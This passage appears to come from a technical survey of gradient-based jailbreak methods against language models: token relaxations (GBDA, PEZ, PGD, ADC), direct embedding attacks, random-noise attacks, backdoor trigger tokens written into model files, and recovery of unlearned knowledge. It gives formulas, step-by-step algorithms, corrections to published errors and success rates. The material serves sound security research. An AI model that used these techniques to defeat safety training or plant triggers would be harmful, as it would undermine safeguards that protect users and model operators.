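Suppose the request is "Name a fruit", the target is "Rose" and the attacker controls one extra token. The search ends with a weight of 0.55 on " flower" and 0.45 on " garden", and a loss of 0.3 (invented numbers). Rounding gives " flower" and raises the loss to 1.8. This increase of 1.5 is the discretisation gap, and it arises because neither token alone achieves the mixture's low loss.

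*JANUS* (2026), a paper on attacking image generators, gives a simple bound on this gap. If $J$ is the attacker's objective, $e$ the continuous input and $\hat{e}$ its rounded version, then

$$|J(e) - J(\hat{e})| \le K \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert,$$

where $K$ is the fastest rate at which $J$ changes in that region. For a language model $K$ is unknown and probably large, so the bound can't predict the gap. It does suggest a remedy, which is to keep the continuous input close to real tokens. The weights (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) and (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) round to the same token, but the first set is 0.81 away from the one-hot vector and the second only 0.02.

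When the weights are kept almost one-hot, the gradient describes only the surroundings of the current token, which is the difficulty that the relaxation was meant to avoid. A search with more freedom usually does better before its result is rounded back to tokens. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) reports a harmless example, in which the aim was to find a 20-token suffix that made small models answer in German. With 20 free embeddings in place of the tokens, the models did so on 97 and 93 per cent of 30 prompts, better than with real tokens and the same objective.

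Six methods handle this trade-off in different ways.

| Method | What the gradient steps change | How it limits the gap |
|---|---|---|
| GBDA | Scores for each token | Runs the model on random samples that are nearly one-hot |
| PEZ | Embeddings | Rounds before computing each gradient |
| PGD | Weights | Forces the weights onto few tokens after each step |
| ADC | Weights | Allows fewer tokens as the attack gets closer to its target |
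| Exponentiated gradient descent | Weights | Adds a penalty for spread-out weights |
| Regularised relaxation | Embeddings | Pulls the embeddings towards the average token |

### Sampling tokens that are almost real

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduced the gradient-based distributional attack (GBDA). It searches for a probability distribution over texts, from which the attacker can draw as many examples as needed. Each position has a score $\theta_v$ for every vocabulary entry $v$, and the softmax of that position's scores gives its token probabilities.

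Drawing a token is a discrete choice, so no gradient passes through it. GBDA replaces the draw with the *Gumbel-softmax*,

$$\tilde{x}_v = \frac{\exp\bigl((\theta_v + g_v)/T\bigr)}{\sum_u \exp\bigl((\theta_u + g_u)/T\bigr)},$$

where each $g_v$ is random noise from the Gumbel distribution and $T$ is a temperature. Choosing the entry with the largest $\theta_v + g_v$ would be an exact draw from the token probabilities. The formula softens that choice, and the softening disappears as $T$ approaches zero.

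If three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the noise is 0.2, 1.1 and −0.3, the sample at $T = 1$ is (0.43, 0.53, 0.04), mostly a mixture of the first two tokens. At $T = 0.1$ it is (0.11, 0.89, 0.00), close to the second token alone. The program runs the model on such samples, uses the gradient to update the scores, and repeats with new noise.

A low temperature makes each sample almost one-hot but, as Geisler and colleagues point out, it doesn't concentrate the distribution the samples are drawn from. In the example, the probabilities are still 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the next draw may well give a different token. With 20 positions like this, the final suffix depends largely on chance. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some samples may fail even when the loss is small, so their program draws up to 100 samples and stops at the first that works.

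This was enough for their original purpose, making text classifiers err by changing a few words. GBDA reduced BERT's accuracy at classifying news stories from 95.1 to 2.5 per cent. Jailbreaks are harder because the suffix has to make a whole string of target tokens likely. Soft-GCG, a more recent attack from *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, uses the same formula but lowers the temperature during the run, so the search can start with broad mixtures of tokens and end near real ones.

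### Rounding before every gradient

*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) introduced PEZ, which runs the model only on real tokens rather than on mixtures of them. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) explains that PEZ stores a continuous embedding for each position. At each step, it finds the nearest real tokens, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the stored embeddings.

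Storing the unrounded values solves a problem seen with one-hot vectors, where a program that rounds after each small step keeps returning to the same token. For example, if embeddings were single numbers, " fruit" might be at 0 and " flower" at 1. With a slope of −2 at " fruit" and a step size of 0.1, the stored value moves to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. After three steps the nearest token is " flower", although no single step was large enough to change the token.

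If the slope at " flower" is +1.5, for example, the next step moves the stored value back to 0.45, where the nearest token is " fruit" again. Both slopes point to the space between the two tokens, which contains no other token, so the program can switch back and forth indefinitely. PEZ reports the loss for real tokens, but it applies the gradients computed at those tokens to stored values that lie elsewhere. Geisler and colleagues say that, before their own work, both GBDA and PEZ had negligible success in jailbreaking safety-trained models.

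*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a method related to PEZ. It stores continuous scores and applies a *straight-through estimator*, which rounds on the way forward and lets the gradient pass back as if no rounding had happened. The paper reports success on all 100 test requests for each of 40 open models, with an average suffix of only 7.34 tokens. Unlike PEZ, however, the attack takes a new target from the model's own replies in every round and lengthens the suffix when the search gets stuck. The same kind of scorer also selects the targets and decides which final replies count as successes. It is therefore hard to tell from this result how much the rounding method contributes.

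### PGD step by step

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack on image classifiers, takes a gradient step and then moves the result back to the nearest permitted point. Geisler and colleagues adapted it to language models in 2024, using non-negative weights that sum to one as the permitted points. These points form the *probability simplex*, whose corners are the one-hot vectors.

Each step has six stages.

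1. *Gradient.* The program runs the model on the relaxed suffix and computes the slope of the loss for every weight.
2. *Update.* It moves all the weights against their slopes, using Adam, a common optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight.
3. *Simplex projection.* It moves the weights at each position to the nearest point on the simplex.
4. *Entropy projection.* If a position's weights are too spread out, it concentrates them.
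5. *Rounding.* It takes the token with the largest weight at each position.
6. *Check.* It runs the model on these tokens and saves them if their loss is the lowest so far.

The next step starts from the projected weights, so rounding doesn't affect the search. The attack returns the best rounded suffix it has saved, regardless of the relaxed loss.

**The simplex projection.** Suppose a gradient step has changed the weights at one position to (0.9, 0.5, −0.1). They sum to 1.3 and one of them is negative. To find the nearest point on the simplex, the program subtracts the same number $\psi$ from each entry and sets any negative result to zero. It chooses $\psi$ so that the remaining entries sum to one. If $\rho$ entries stay positive and $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_\rho$ are their values before the subtraction, then

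$$\psi = \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{\rho} \mu_j - 1\right).$$

Here two entries stay positive, so $\psi = (0.9 + 0.5 - 1)/2 = 0.2$ and the result is (0.7, 0.3, 0). The third token gets zero weight, whereas a softmax would leave some weight on every token, so the simplex projection by itself reduces the gap.

The formula in the 2024 paper lacks the brackets, so anyone implementing it from there needs to add them. Without them, $\psi$ would be −0.3 and the weights would become (1.2, 0.8, 0.2). The formula is correct in the appendix of Geisler and colleagues' 2025 paper on REINFORCE.

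**The entropy projection.** The measure of spread is the Gini index,

$$S(p) = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2,$$

which is the probability that two independent draws from the weights give different tokens. It is 0 for a one-hot vector and $1 - 1/n$ for $n$ equal weights. For (0.7, 0.3, 0) it is 1 − 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.42.

Suppose the program wants an entropy of at most 0.30. Let $c$ be the centre of the tokens still in play, which gives each of the $n$ non-zero entries the weight $1/n$. Because the weights sum to one, their squared distance from $c$ equals $1 - S(p) - 1/n$. Lower entropy therefore means greater distance from the centre, and an entropy of 0.30 corresponds to a distance of

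$$R = \sqrt{1 - 0.30 - \tfrac{1}{2}} \approx 0.447.$$

The current weights are only 0.283 away from the centre, (0.5, 0.5, 0). The program multiplies their offset from the centre by 0.447/0.283 ≈ 1.58 and gets about (0.816, 0.184, 0), whose entropy is 0.30.

The algorithm printed in the 2024 paper and the later appendix has the test for this step backwards. It returns the weights unchanged if $R$ is at least as large as their distance from the centre. That condition holds in the example, so the algorithm would leave the entropy at 0.42. It would also pull (0.95, 0.05, 0), which is already well concentrated, back to (0.816, 0.184, 0). Both outcomes contradict the stated aim, so the algorithm must instead leave the weights alone if their distance from the centre is at least $R$, and push them outwards otherwise.

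With more than two tokens, the push can make some weights negative, so the program has to apply the simplex projection again. For example, it turns (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) into about (0.54, 0.46, 0). The third token's weight is now zero, but the entropy is 0.50, still far above the limit of 0.30. A second application gives (0.82, 0.18, 0), which reaches the limit. Geisler and colleagues accept this imprecision because repeated steps eventually bring the entropy down to the limit.

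The gradient step can change which token has the largest weight, but neither projection can. The projections help because the attacker then computes the gradient on an input that resembles the one they will finally use.

**Schedules and resets.** The entropy limit starts loose and tightens over the first part of the run. It then loosens and tightens in cycles along with the learning rate, giving the search repeated chances to leave a poor suffix. According to the 2025 appendix, the limit's strength also depends on the difference between the relaxed and rounded loss. After 100 steps without improvement, the program restarts from its best rounded suffix or, half the time, from a promising suffix for another request in the same batch.

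The original version can also vary the suffix's length by using the gradient to gradually add or remove tokens. Each position $i$ has a presence value $m_i$ between 0 and 1, and the program adds $\log m_i + \log m_j$ to the attention score between positions $i$ and $j$. A value of 1 leaves the scores unchanged, 0 prevents other tokens from attending to the position, and 0.5 halves the attention they give it before the model rescales the attention weights to sum to one.

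### How well PGD worked

Geisler and colleagues tested PGD, GCG and GBDA on 100 harmful requests. The table below shows the results for Vicuna 7B, version 1.3. Its last column is the speed multiplied by 60.

| Attack | ASR after 60 seconds (%) | Iterations per second | Iterations in 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87 | 28.2 | about 1,690 |
| GCG | 83 | 0.3 | 18 |
| GBDA | 40 | 29.3 | about 1,760 |

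PGD and GBDA run at nearly the same speed, so the difference in their results comes from the method. This is strong evidence that the choice of relaxation matters, especially since the researchers tried at least as many settings for GBDA as for PGD.

The comparison with GCG needs more care. The times are amortised: PGD attacked 25 requests in parallel, and the researchers divided the total time by 25. Sixty seconds per request therefore means 25 minutes for the whole batch, and somebody with a single request would see a smaller advantage. GCG ran with 256 candidates per step, half its usual number, because of limited memory. At 0.3 steps per second, it still evaluated about 77 candidates each second. PGD needs two forward passes and one backward pass per iteration, or roughly 85 passes per second, so the two programs did similar amounts of work. PGD's speed comes from updating the suffix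 after every few passes, while GCG waits for all 256 candidates. (How they compare under equal FLOPs is a separate question.)

The success rates are probably too high. They come from Zou and colleagues' check for refusal phrases, applied to three 2023 models, Vicuna and two versions of Falcon 7B. Half of the test requests were also used to tune PGD's settings on Vicuna.

In the later tests with HarmBench's judge and the usual target, PGD did worse than GCG on Llama 2 and better on Llama 3. This comparison was also uneven, because Geisler and colleagues let PGD optimize 25 tokens before the request and 25 after it, while GCG optimized a 20-token suffix.

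The researchers also removed PGD's extra features to see what each contributed. The table gives the mean loss on Vicuna with its standard error.

| Variable length | Entropy projection | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.092 ± 0.014 |
| Yes | No | 0.085 ± 0.010 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.078 ± 0.009 |

Each addition lowers the average loss, but by less than the standard errors, so the experiment doesn't establish that the entropy projection helps. Most of the gain over GBDA must come from working directly on the simplex, as Geisler and colleagues conclude. In one example run on Falcon with both projections, PGD narrowed the choice at each position from about 65,000 tokens to 10. Even so, PGD sometimes needed many iterations to find a prompt that was better after rounding.

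PGD's main advantage is that each step takes little compute, and a compute-heavy loss removes that advantage. Scoring whole replies with REINFORCE multiplied the compute per PGD step by 33.3 on average. The increase was proportionally much smaller for GCG because its steps already take so much compute.

### Tightening the limit as the attack succeeds

PGD's entropy limit mainly follows a schedule. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, instead tie the limit to the search's progress. They had found that rounding a fully relaxed solution made the loss "increase sharply". Their method, ADC, counts how many tokens of the target string the model still predicts wrongly, and sets the number of tokens allowed at each position to

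$$S = \exp(\text{number of wrong target tokens}).$$

With 11 wrong tokens, $S$ is about 60,000, which exceeds Llama 2's entire vocabulary of 32,000, so there is no restriction. $S$ falls to 148 with five wrong tokens and 2.7 with one. When every target token is right, $S$ is 1 and each position must hold a single real token. When $S$ is fractional, the program rounds it up at some randomly chosen positions and down at the rest. For example, if $S$ is 2.7 and the suffix has 20 positions, it keeps three tokens at 14 positions and two at the other six.

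After each gradient step, ADC keeps the $S$ largest weights at a position, sets the others to zero and rescales the kept weights to sum to one. Hu and colleagues argue that a softmax can get the search stuck, because the gradient it passes to a token's score is proportional to that token's weight, so the score barely changes once the weight is near zero. ADC updates the weights directly, without a softmax, so a discarded token still receives a gradient that isn't scaled by its weight and can return.

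To test the adaptive rule, they also ran the attack with a fixed number of tokens per position. The figures are percentage success rates on AdvBench, as scored by HarmBench's judge.

| Tokens allowed per position | Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 63.1 | 29.0 |
| Always 2 | 98.8 | 62.3 |
| Always 3 | 98.5 | 0.0 |
| Adaptive | 99.8 | 96.2 |

This is much clearer evidence that controlling the spread matters than PGD's ablation provides. On Llama 2, allowing one token leaves the search too little freedom, while permanently allowing three lets it settle on mixtures that no longer work after rounding. A large momentum matters just as much. Without it, the adaptive version succeeded on 4 per cent of requests on Llama 2.

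GCG reached 53.8 per cent on the same Llama 2 requests. ADC ran 16 searches in parallel for up to 5,000 steps each. Hu and colleagues put its maximum compute at 93 per cent of GCG's, or 240,000 forward passes against 257,000. (They print a figure ten times as large for GCG, but 500 steps of 514 passes come to 257,000.) Their count treats each check of a rounded suffix as one pass, although generating and judging a long reply would take far more. Both attacks stop at the first success. ADC checks a suffix after every step of every search, so it has up to 80,000 chances to find one that the judge accepts, many more than GCG has in 500 steps.

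When the model had to reproduce given strings exactly, ADC succeeded 32.6 per cent of the time on Llama 2, compared with 41.3 per cent for GCG. ADC's fixed learning rate is large, which makes the last small improvements difficult. A combined version, ADC+, runs eight relaxed searches and passes the best result to GCG for 100 steps. It reached 75.4 per cent with two thirds of GCG's usual maximum compute. The relaxed search seems to be good at finding a promising region, and GCG at making the last improvements.

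### Penalising spread instead of forbidding it

Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent*, avoid the simplex projection by multiplying the weights instead of adding to them. Each weight $x_v$ with slope $g_v$ becomes

$$x_v \leftarrow \frac{x_v\, e^{-\eta g_v}}{\sum_u x_u\, e^{-\eta g_u}},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Suppose the weights are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the slopes are (1, −1, 0) and $\eta$ is 0.5. The multiplication gives (0.36, 0.49, 0.10), and dividing by the sum gives (0.38, 0.52, 0.10). The weights stay positive and sum to one automatically, and the second token has taken the lead.

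Because the update multiplies each weight by a factor, a weight never quite reaches zero, but a very small one grows back slowly. At the study's learning rate of 0.1, a weight of one millionth whose slope stays at −1 needs about 138 steps to grow a millionfold, ignoring the rescaling. Hu and colleagues' objection to the softmax therefore applies here too, though less severely.

The researchers report that PGD's entropy projection still left a large rounding error in their tests. They instead use two penalties, which they increase during the run. The more important one is the negative logarithm of the largest weight at each position, which falls as the weights concentrate. The other is an entropy term, but the sign printed in the paper would make it reward spreading the weights out. The average largest weight still rose when they added both terms, so either the sign is a misprint or the first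 penalty outweighs the second.

They also prove that the basic update converges to a point where the relaxed loss has zero gradient, if the loss is smooth and the learning rate is small. The proof doesn't cover the version they tested, which adds Adam, and it doesn't guarantee anything about the loss after rounding.

*Regularised relaxation*, from the same university, keeps the search close to real tokens with an even simpler penalty. Chacko, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation*, optimise the embeddings $e_i$ directly and minimise

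$$L + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i \lVert e_i - \bar{e} \rVert^2,$$

where $\bar{e}$ is the average of all token embeddings. Unrestricted embeddings can drift far away from every token. The penalty keeps them in the region where the tokens lie, although it doesn't draw them towards any particular one. Since the average is close to zero, the researchers get nearly the same effect from weight decay, a standard option that shrinks the embeddings a little at each step. The program rounds once, at the end, by taking the nearest token at each position.

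The two studies used the same pair of judges and report the same figures for GCG, PGD and a third comparison method, so the table below combines their results. The third method runs the unrestricted embedding attack from *Soft Prompt Threats* and rounds the result to tokens. An attack succeeded if one judge classified the reply as harmful and the other scored it above 5. Each figure is the percentage of 200 requests, 50 from each of four benchmarks, on which the attack succeeded.

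| Model | GCG | PGD | Rounded soft prompt | Exponentiated descent | Regularised relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 13.5 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 20.5 | 38.0 |
| Vicuna 7B | 25.5 | 29.5 | 19.0 | 31.5 | 63.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.5 | 46.0 | 30.0 | 60.0 | 67.0 |
| Falcon 7B | 47.5 | 25.0 | 19.5 | 50.5 | 54.5 |
| MPT 7B | 43.0 | 24.5 | 20.5 | 45.5 | 52.0 |

Both new methods beat the others on every model, but the figures for GCG and PGD are unusually low. Chacko and colleagues gave every method 250 steps, which is half of GCG's usual run and a twentieth of the 5,000 that Geisler and colleagues gave PGD in 2025. Chacko's team also had to write their own version of PGD, because no public code existed, and set its step size to 0.01 instead of the original 0.11. Copying the entropy test as printed would have weakened PGD further.

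In Chacko and colleagues' own ablation, weight decay accounts for most of the attack's success on Vicuna but not on Llama 2. Adding it raised the success rate from 19.5 to 58.5 per cent on Vicuna, but only from 33.0 to 40.5 per cent on Llama 2. The plain rounded attack had a success rate of only 6.0 per cent on Llama 2, so most of the improvement there must come from other changes, such as the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule or the limit on gradient size.

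### Recognising a discretisation gap

An evaluator who records only the relaxed loss can't tell a working hybrid attack from a failed one. A useful log contains the relaxed loss, the loss on the rounded tokens, the loss after typing the rounded suffix as text, and the average of the largest weights. Four typical outcomes, with invented numbers, look like this.

| Relaxed loss | Rounded loss | Loss on typed text | Mean largest weight | Likely state of the search |
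|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 0.31 | It found a mixture that no single tokens can replace |
| 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.99 | It settled on poor tokens too early |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.9 | 0.96 | It found tokens that the tokenizer doesn't produce |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.96 | It worked |

The first row shows the characteristic failure of a hybrid attack, in which the relaxed loss falls steadily while the rounded loss stays the same. More steps will improve only the mixture. The evaluator can tighten the entropy limit, allow fewer tokens per position or increase the penalty. But a short flat stretch in the rounded loss is normal, because many small changes to the weights don't change which token has the largest weight. Geisler and colleagues list this as a difference from GCG, where every candidate changes a token.

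The second row has no gap to close. The weights concentrated before the search had found anything useful, so the remedy is a looser limit at the start or several runs from different random weights.

The third row requires a change to the rounding step. In GBDA's original tests, converting the result to text and back changed about 2 per cent of tokens, and the attacks still worked. The same conversion may be more likely to break an optimised suffix of unrelated tokens. The 2025 version of PGD therefore decodes and re-encodes the suffix each time it rounds, so that the loss it records is for a prompt someone could type.

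## Optimising embeddings directly

A continuous attack skips the rounding step that limits the hybrid methods. The best-known version, from *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn et al.), appends a few free vectors to the request and adjusts them until the model is likely to begin its reply with the target string.

### The signed-gradient update

Let $e$ stand for the embeddings of the request and $a$ for the attacker's vectors, which start as the embeddings of exclamation marks. Each iteration runs the model forwards and backwards once and then applies

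$$a \leftarrow a - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_a L(e, a)\bigr),$$

where $L$ is the token-forcing loss and the step size $\alpha$ is 0.001. The request's embeddings and the model's weights stay as they are.

The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope. Suppose one of the attacker's vectors has three numbers, (0.010, −0.020, 0.005), with slopes (4.0, −0.3, 0.0002). The signed update moves every number by 0.001 and gives (0.009, −0.019, 0.004). An ordinary gradient step with the same $\alpha$ gives (0.0060, −0.0197, 0.0050), so the first number moves four times as far as in the signed update and the third barely moves. When Schwinn and colleagues first described the attack in 2023, they found that it also worked without the sign function but needed about ten times as many iterations.

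GCG changes one token per step, while this attack changes every number in every vector. An embedding in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 numbers, so an attack with 20 vectors adjusts 81,920 numbers in each iteration. Nothing pulls the vectors back towards real tokens. Only the schedule limits how far they move, since 200 iterations with a step size of 0.001 can change each number by at most 0.2.

The 2023 version could also change the embeddings of the prompt itself, and the model sometimes got stuck repeating one harmful phrase. The 2024 version leaves those embeddings unchanged, because the researchers feared that changing them would overfit the attack to the target and spoil the text that follows.

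An individual attack finds separate vectors for each request, while a universal attack finds one set of vectors that minimises the average loss over many requests, as in the search for a universal suffix.

### What the 2024 success rates counted

Schwinn and colleagues ran their attacks on AdvBench for 200 iterations and tested the reply after every tenth iteration. Their cumulative measure counts an attack on a request as successful if any of these 20 replies passes. They also report stricter measures based on a single reply. For individual attacks, they use the reply from the first iteration that triggers the target string, and for universal attacks, the reply from the last iteration. The table gives percentages for the two chat models in the study.

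| Model | Attack | Measure | 1 vector | 5 vectors | 20 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Individual | Any reply | 89.4 | 96.7 | 100 |
| | | First affirmative reply | 53.8 | 58.8 | 68.5 |
| | Universal | Any reply | 99.6 | 98.1 | 98.3 |
| | | Last reply | 79.4 | 88.5 | 95.6 |
| Vicuna 7B | Individual | Any reply | 99.4 | 98.8 | 97.9 |
| | | First affirmative reply | 93.7 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
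| | Universal | Any reply | 98.1 | 97.9 | 97.7 |
| | | Last reply | 85.4 | 87.1 | 71.2 |

With the best number of vectors for each model, individual attacks reached a cumulative success rate of at least 99.4 per cent on all four models in the study. They needed 9 iterations on average, or 18 passes through the network, to get an affirmative reply. A full GCG run takes about 257,000 passes.

With 20 vectors on Llama 2, the success rate rose from 68.5 to 100 per cent when an attack counted as successful if any attempt succeeded. This is a fair measure of what a persistent attacker can achieve, but, as with Best-of-N, it also allows more chances for errors by the judge, which in this study was only a list of refusal phrases.

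The test program also inserted the target string after the attacker's vectors and let the model continue from there. This is prefilling, which Qi and colleagues found effective without any optimised vectors. A control run with the target string alone would show how much the vectors add. The other two models were unusual targets for a jailbreak because Mistral-7B-v0.1 is a base model without safety training and LlamaGuard is a classifier for unsafe text.

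Universal attacks worked on new requests. When the researchers optimised on 130 requests and tested on the other 390, the attack on Llama 2 succeeded on at least 98.5 per cent of the new requests at some point in the run, but at the last iteration the rate was 89.7 per cent with one vector and 66.9 per cent with 20. The last iteration did worse than earlier ones in every setting, probably because the vectors had begun to overfit the training requests. Saving vectors from earlier in the run is therefore worthwhile, as it is with GCG's suffixes.

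### Keeping the vectors close to real tokens

Some continuous attacks limit how much they change the embeddings, as image attacks do with pixels. If $\delta$ is the difference between the current embeddings and the original ones, and $\epsilon$ is the limit, the program replaces $\delta$ with $\epsilon\,\delta/\lVert\delta\rVert$ whenever $\lVert\delta\rVert$ exceeds $\epsilon$. With a limit of 0.5, a change of length 0.8 shrinks to length 0.5 and keeps its direction. *MIXAT* uses a limit of this general kind. Someone attacking their own copy of a model has no reason to set a limit, but researchers can use one to adjust an attack's strength.

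Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, use a penalty instead. They change the embeddings $E$ of the prompt itself, starting from $E_0$, and minimise

$$L + \lambda \lVert E - E_0 \rVert^2.$$

The changes were so small that rounding each vector to its nearest token always gave back the original prompt. Typing that prompt therefore sends only the plain request, without the attack, though the researchers present the unchanged visible text as stealth.

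Limiting how far the vectors can move may be a poor way to control an attack's strength. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), a paper on a defence, examined successful attacks that had no such limit and found that the vectors kept almost the same length and direction as the originals. Its experiments therefore restrict which numbers in each vector the attacker may change. In Gemma 2 9B, for example, an attacker allowed 3.125 per cent of the dimensions can change only the same 112 of the 3,584 numbers in every vector. Without such a restriction, the attacks "essentially always succeed against all methods".

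### Results on newer models

Two studies from 2026 repeated the attack from *Soft Prompt Threats* on newer open models, and both found it weaker than the 2024 figures suggest. Li and colleagues used AdvBench to compare it with their own attack. They checked each reply for refusal phrases and also had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 judge it, counting it as harmful only if both models agreed. Their attack makes up to four passes per request. If a pass fails the refusal-phrase test, the attack starts again with a longer target that adds, for instance, the start of a numbered list. All figures are percentages.

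| Model | Appended vectors, phrases | Appended vectors, judges | Changed prompt, first pass, phrases | Changed prompt, all passes, phrases | Changed prompt, all passes, judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 69.8 | 46.2 | 47.7 | 70.6 | 78.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 40.6 | 49.2 | 21.7 | 59.6 | 71.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 18.9 | 18.3 | 19.2 | 38.7 | 72.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.7 | 18.1 | 62.1 | 88.3 | 75.6 |

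On Llama 3.2, the older attack's success rate was 82.7 per cent when measured with the refusal-phrase list and 18.1 per cent when measured by the judges. Many replies that contain no refusal phrases are empty, repetitive or off topic. In one, the model agreed to a dangerous request and then listed flour, water and baking powder. The list can also undercount successes, because a harmful reply that warns the reader about the law may contain one of its phrases. On Qwen3, this made the new attack's success rate appear to be half of what the judges found.

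The new attack clearly scores higher overall, but this doesn't show that changing the prompt's own embeddings is better than appending vectors. After the first pass, the new attack's refusal-phrase scores were well below the older attack's on three models and about equal on the fourth. Much of its overall lead may come from the repeated attempts and the longer targets.

Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, add random Gaussian noise to the prompt's embeddings instead of optimising them. They generate a reply and, if it is harmless, try again with fresh noise. They tested this and several other attacks on the 100 requests in JailbreakBench. In the first two columns below, a request counts as broken if any of 20 replies was harmful. Claude Opus 4.6 classified the replies, and the researchers checked every one it marked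 as unsafe.

| Model | Plain request (%) | Appended optimised vectors (%) | Random noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 58 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13 | 95 | 100 |
| Phi-4-mini | 16 | 75 | 100 |
| GLM-4 9B | 56 | 88 | 100 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 99 | 70 | 100 |

The optimised vectors produced harmful replies 81 per cent of the time on average, compared with 48 per cent for the plain request. SmolLM3 and Mistral already complied with almost all the plain requests, and on Mistral the attack produced fewer harmful replies than no attack. Vectors that make the opening likely can evidently degrade the rest of the reply.

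The noise must be strong enough to disturb the refusal but weak enough to leave the request intelligible. If it is too strong, the model writes nonsense or repeats itself. The researchers tried several strengths on a small sample of requests and chose the best one for each model. On Qwen2.5, noise broke 93 per cent of requests within 20 replies, slightly fewer than the optimised vectors did. The researchers kept sampling for the last seven requests, which took up to 160 replies. They found that extra replies didn't help the other attacks. But on Llama 3.1 and Phi-4-mini, noise broke every request within 20 replies, while the optimised vectors left a quarter or more unbroken. A low score from the optimised attack is therefore weak evidence that a model can withstand changes to its embeddings.

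The largest model in either study has 9 billion parameters, so neither gives direct evidence about the largest open models.

### Why the vectors cannot become text

*One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (October 2025) gives the clearest analysis of converting optimised embeddings back to text. Its attack aims to keep a reasoning model from reaching an answer, not to elicit harmful replies. It places one optimised vector before a maths problem to make the model write "Wait" or "But" after each sentence. In a first test on R1-Llama, with 50 school-level problems, every reply ran to the limit of 4,000 tokens, compared with 2 per cent without the vector.

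When the researchers rounded the vector to the nearest token, the loss typically went back to where it had been before the optimisation.

They first tested whether any small change to the vector would ruin it. They trained two vectors from different random seeds and measured the loss at points on the straight line between them. The loss stayed low around each end, so both vectors tolerated small changes. But when they rounded the points to tokens, the loss was high along the whole line, including at the two ends.

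Next they tried to widen the vector's tolerance by adding random noise to it at every training step. Training still produced a vector that worked with noise of standard deviation 0.2, about ten times the spread of the numbers in the model's real embeddings, but rounding it still broke the attack. They also tried rounding the vector every 300 steps and resuming training from the resulting token. The loss recovered after each rounding but jumped again at the next, and the jumps did not shrink. Other distance measures worked no better.

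The vector had survived large random changes, but the noise training still failed, probably because rounding is not random. Suppose the vector equals a token's embedding plus a learned offset. Random noise adds to the offset but leaves it in place, while rounding to that token removes the offset, which is the whole attack. This happens to the vectors that Li and colleagues optimise, where rounding restores the plain request.

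An attacker can make such a vector typeable only by changing the model. Yang, Backes and colleagues (2024), in *SOS! Soft Prompt Attack Against Open-Source Large Language Models*, write the optimised vector into the model file as the embedding of a rare token. Whoever downloads the altered file can then trigger the attack by typing that token. With the token in the prompt, Vicuna-7B refused only 4 of 100 harmful questions. The 2025 attack ended up using the same method. Both attacks require the victim to run an altered file, so they are evidence about the risks of redistributed models, not about prompts typed into an unaltered one.

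### Why the vectors rarely transfer

A vector also tends to lose its effect in another model, even one that behaves identically. Suppose two models compute the same answers from the same two internal numbers but store them in opposite order, and only the number that the first model stores first affects the output. Adding 1 to whichever number is stored first changes the first model's output but not the second's. Typing the same text into both models still gives the same answer.

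Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, prove a general version of this for a simple network whose output is $w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the internal representation of the input. A second network computes the same function, but with its representation rotated. An attack on the text transfers perfectly. If the attacker adds the best possible vector for the first network to the second network's representation, the ratio of the two effects is

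$$R = \frac{w \cdot Qw}{\lVert w \rVert^2},$$

where $Q$ is the rotation. For a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, $R$ is positive or negative with equal probability, and its average size is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$. With $H = 4{,}096$ that is 1.2 per cent, so nearly all of the effect disappears.

Real models differ by more than a rotation, so the researchers also tested transfer experimentally. They optimised 80 vectors to work on many AdvBench requests and tried them on other models with embeddings of the same length. The vectors mostly did not increase harmful replies when moved between independently trained models. They did transfer consistently between 13 versions of one Llama 3 model, made by fine-tuning it on three datasets, often with no loss of success.

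The internal representations fit this pattern. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction, was above 0.9 between the fine-tuned versions and below 0.05 between independent models. An attacker who has the base model can therefore expect some success on closely related models, provided they also accept vectors as input. However, the attacks varied greatly between random seeds, which the researchers say limits what they can conclude about language models.

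### Recovering knowledge that a model was trained to forget

Schwinn and colleagues also used their attack to test *unlearning*, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. They mainly tested a version of Llama-2-7B that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They asked it 55 questions and optimised vectors to make it begin its reply by agreeing to answer, without including the answer in the target text. When asked for the name of Harry's godfather, the unlearned model produced text about a different novel. When the attack used the target "Yes, Harry's godfather is", the model continued with "none other than Sirius Black".

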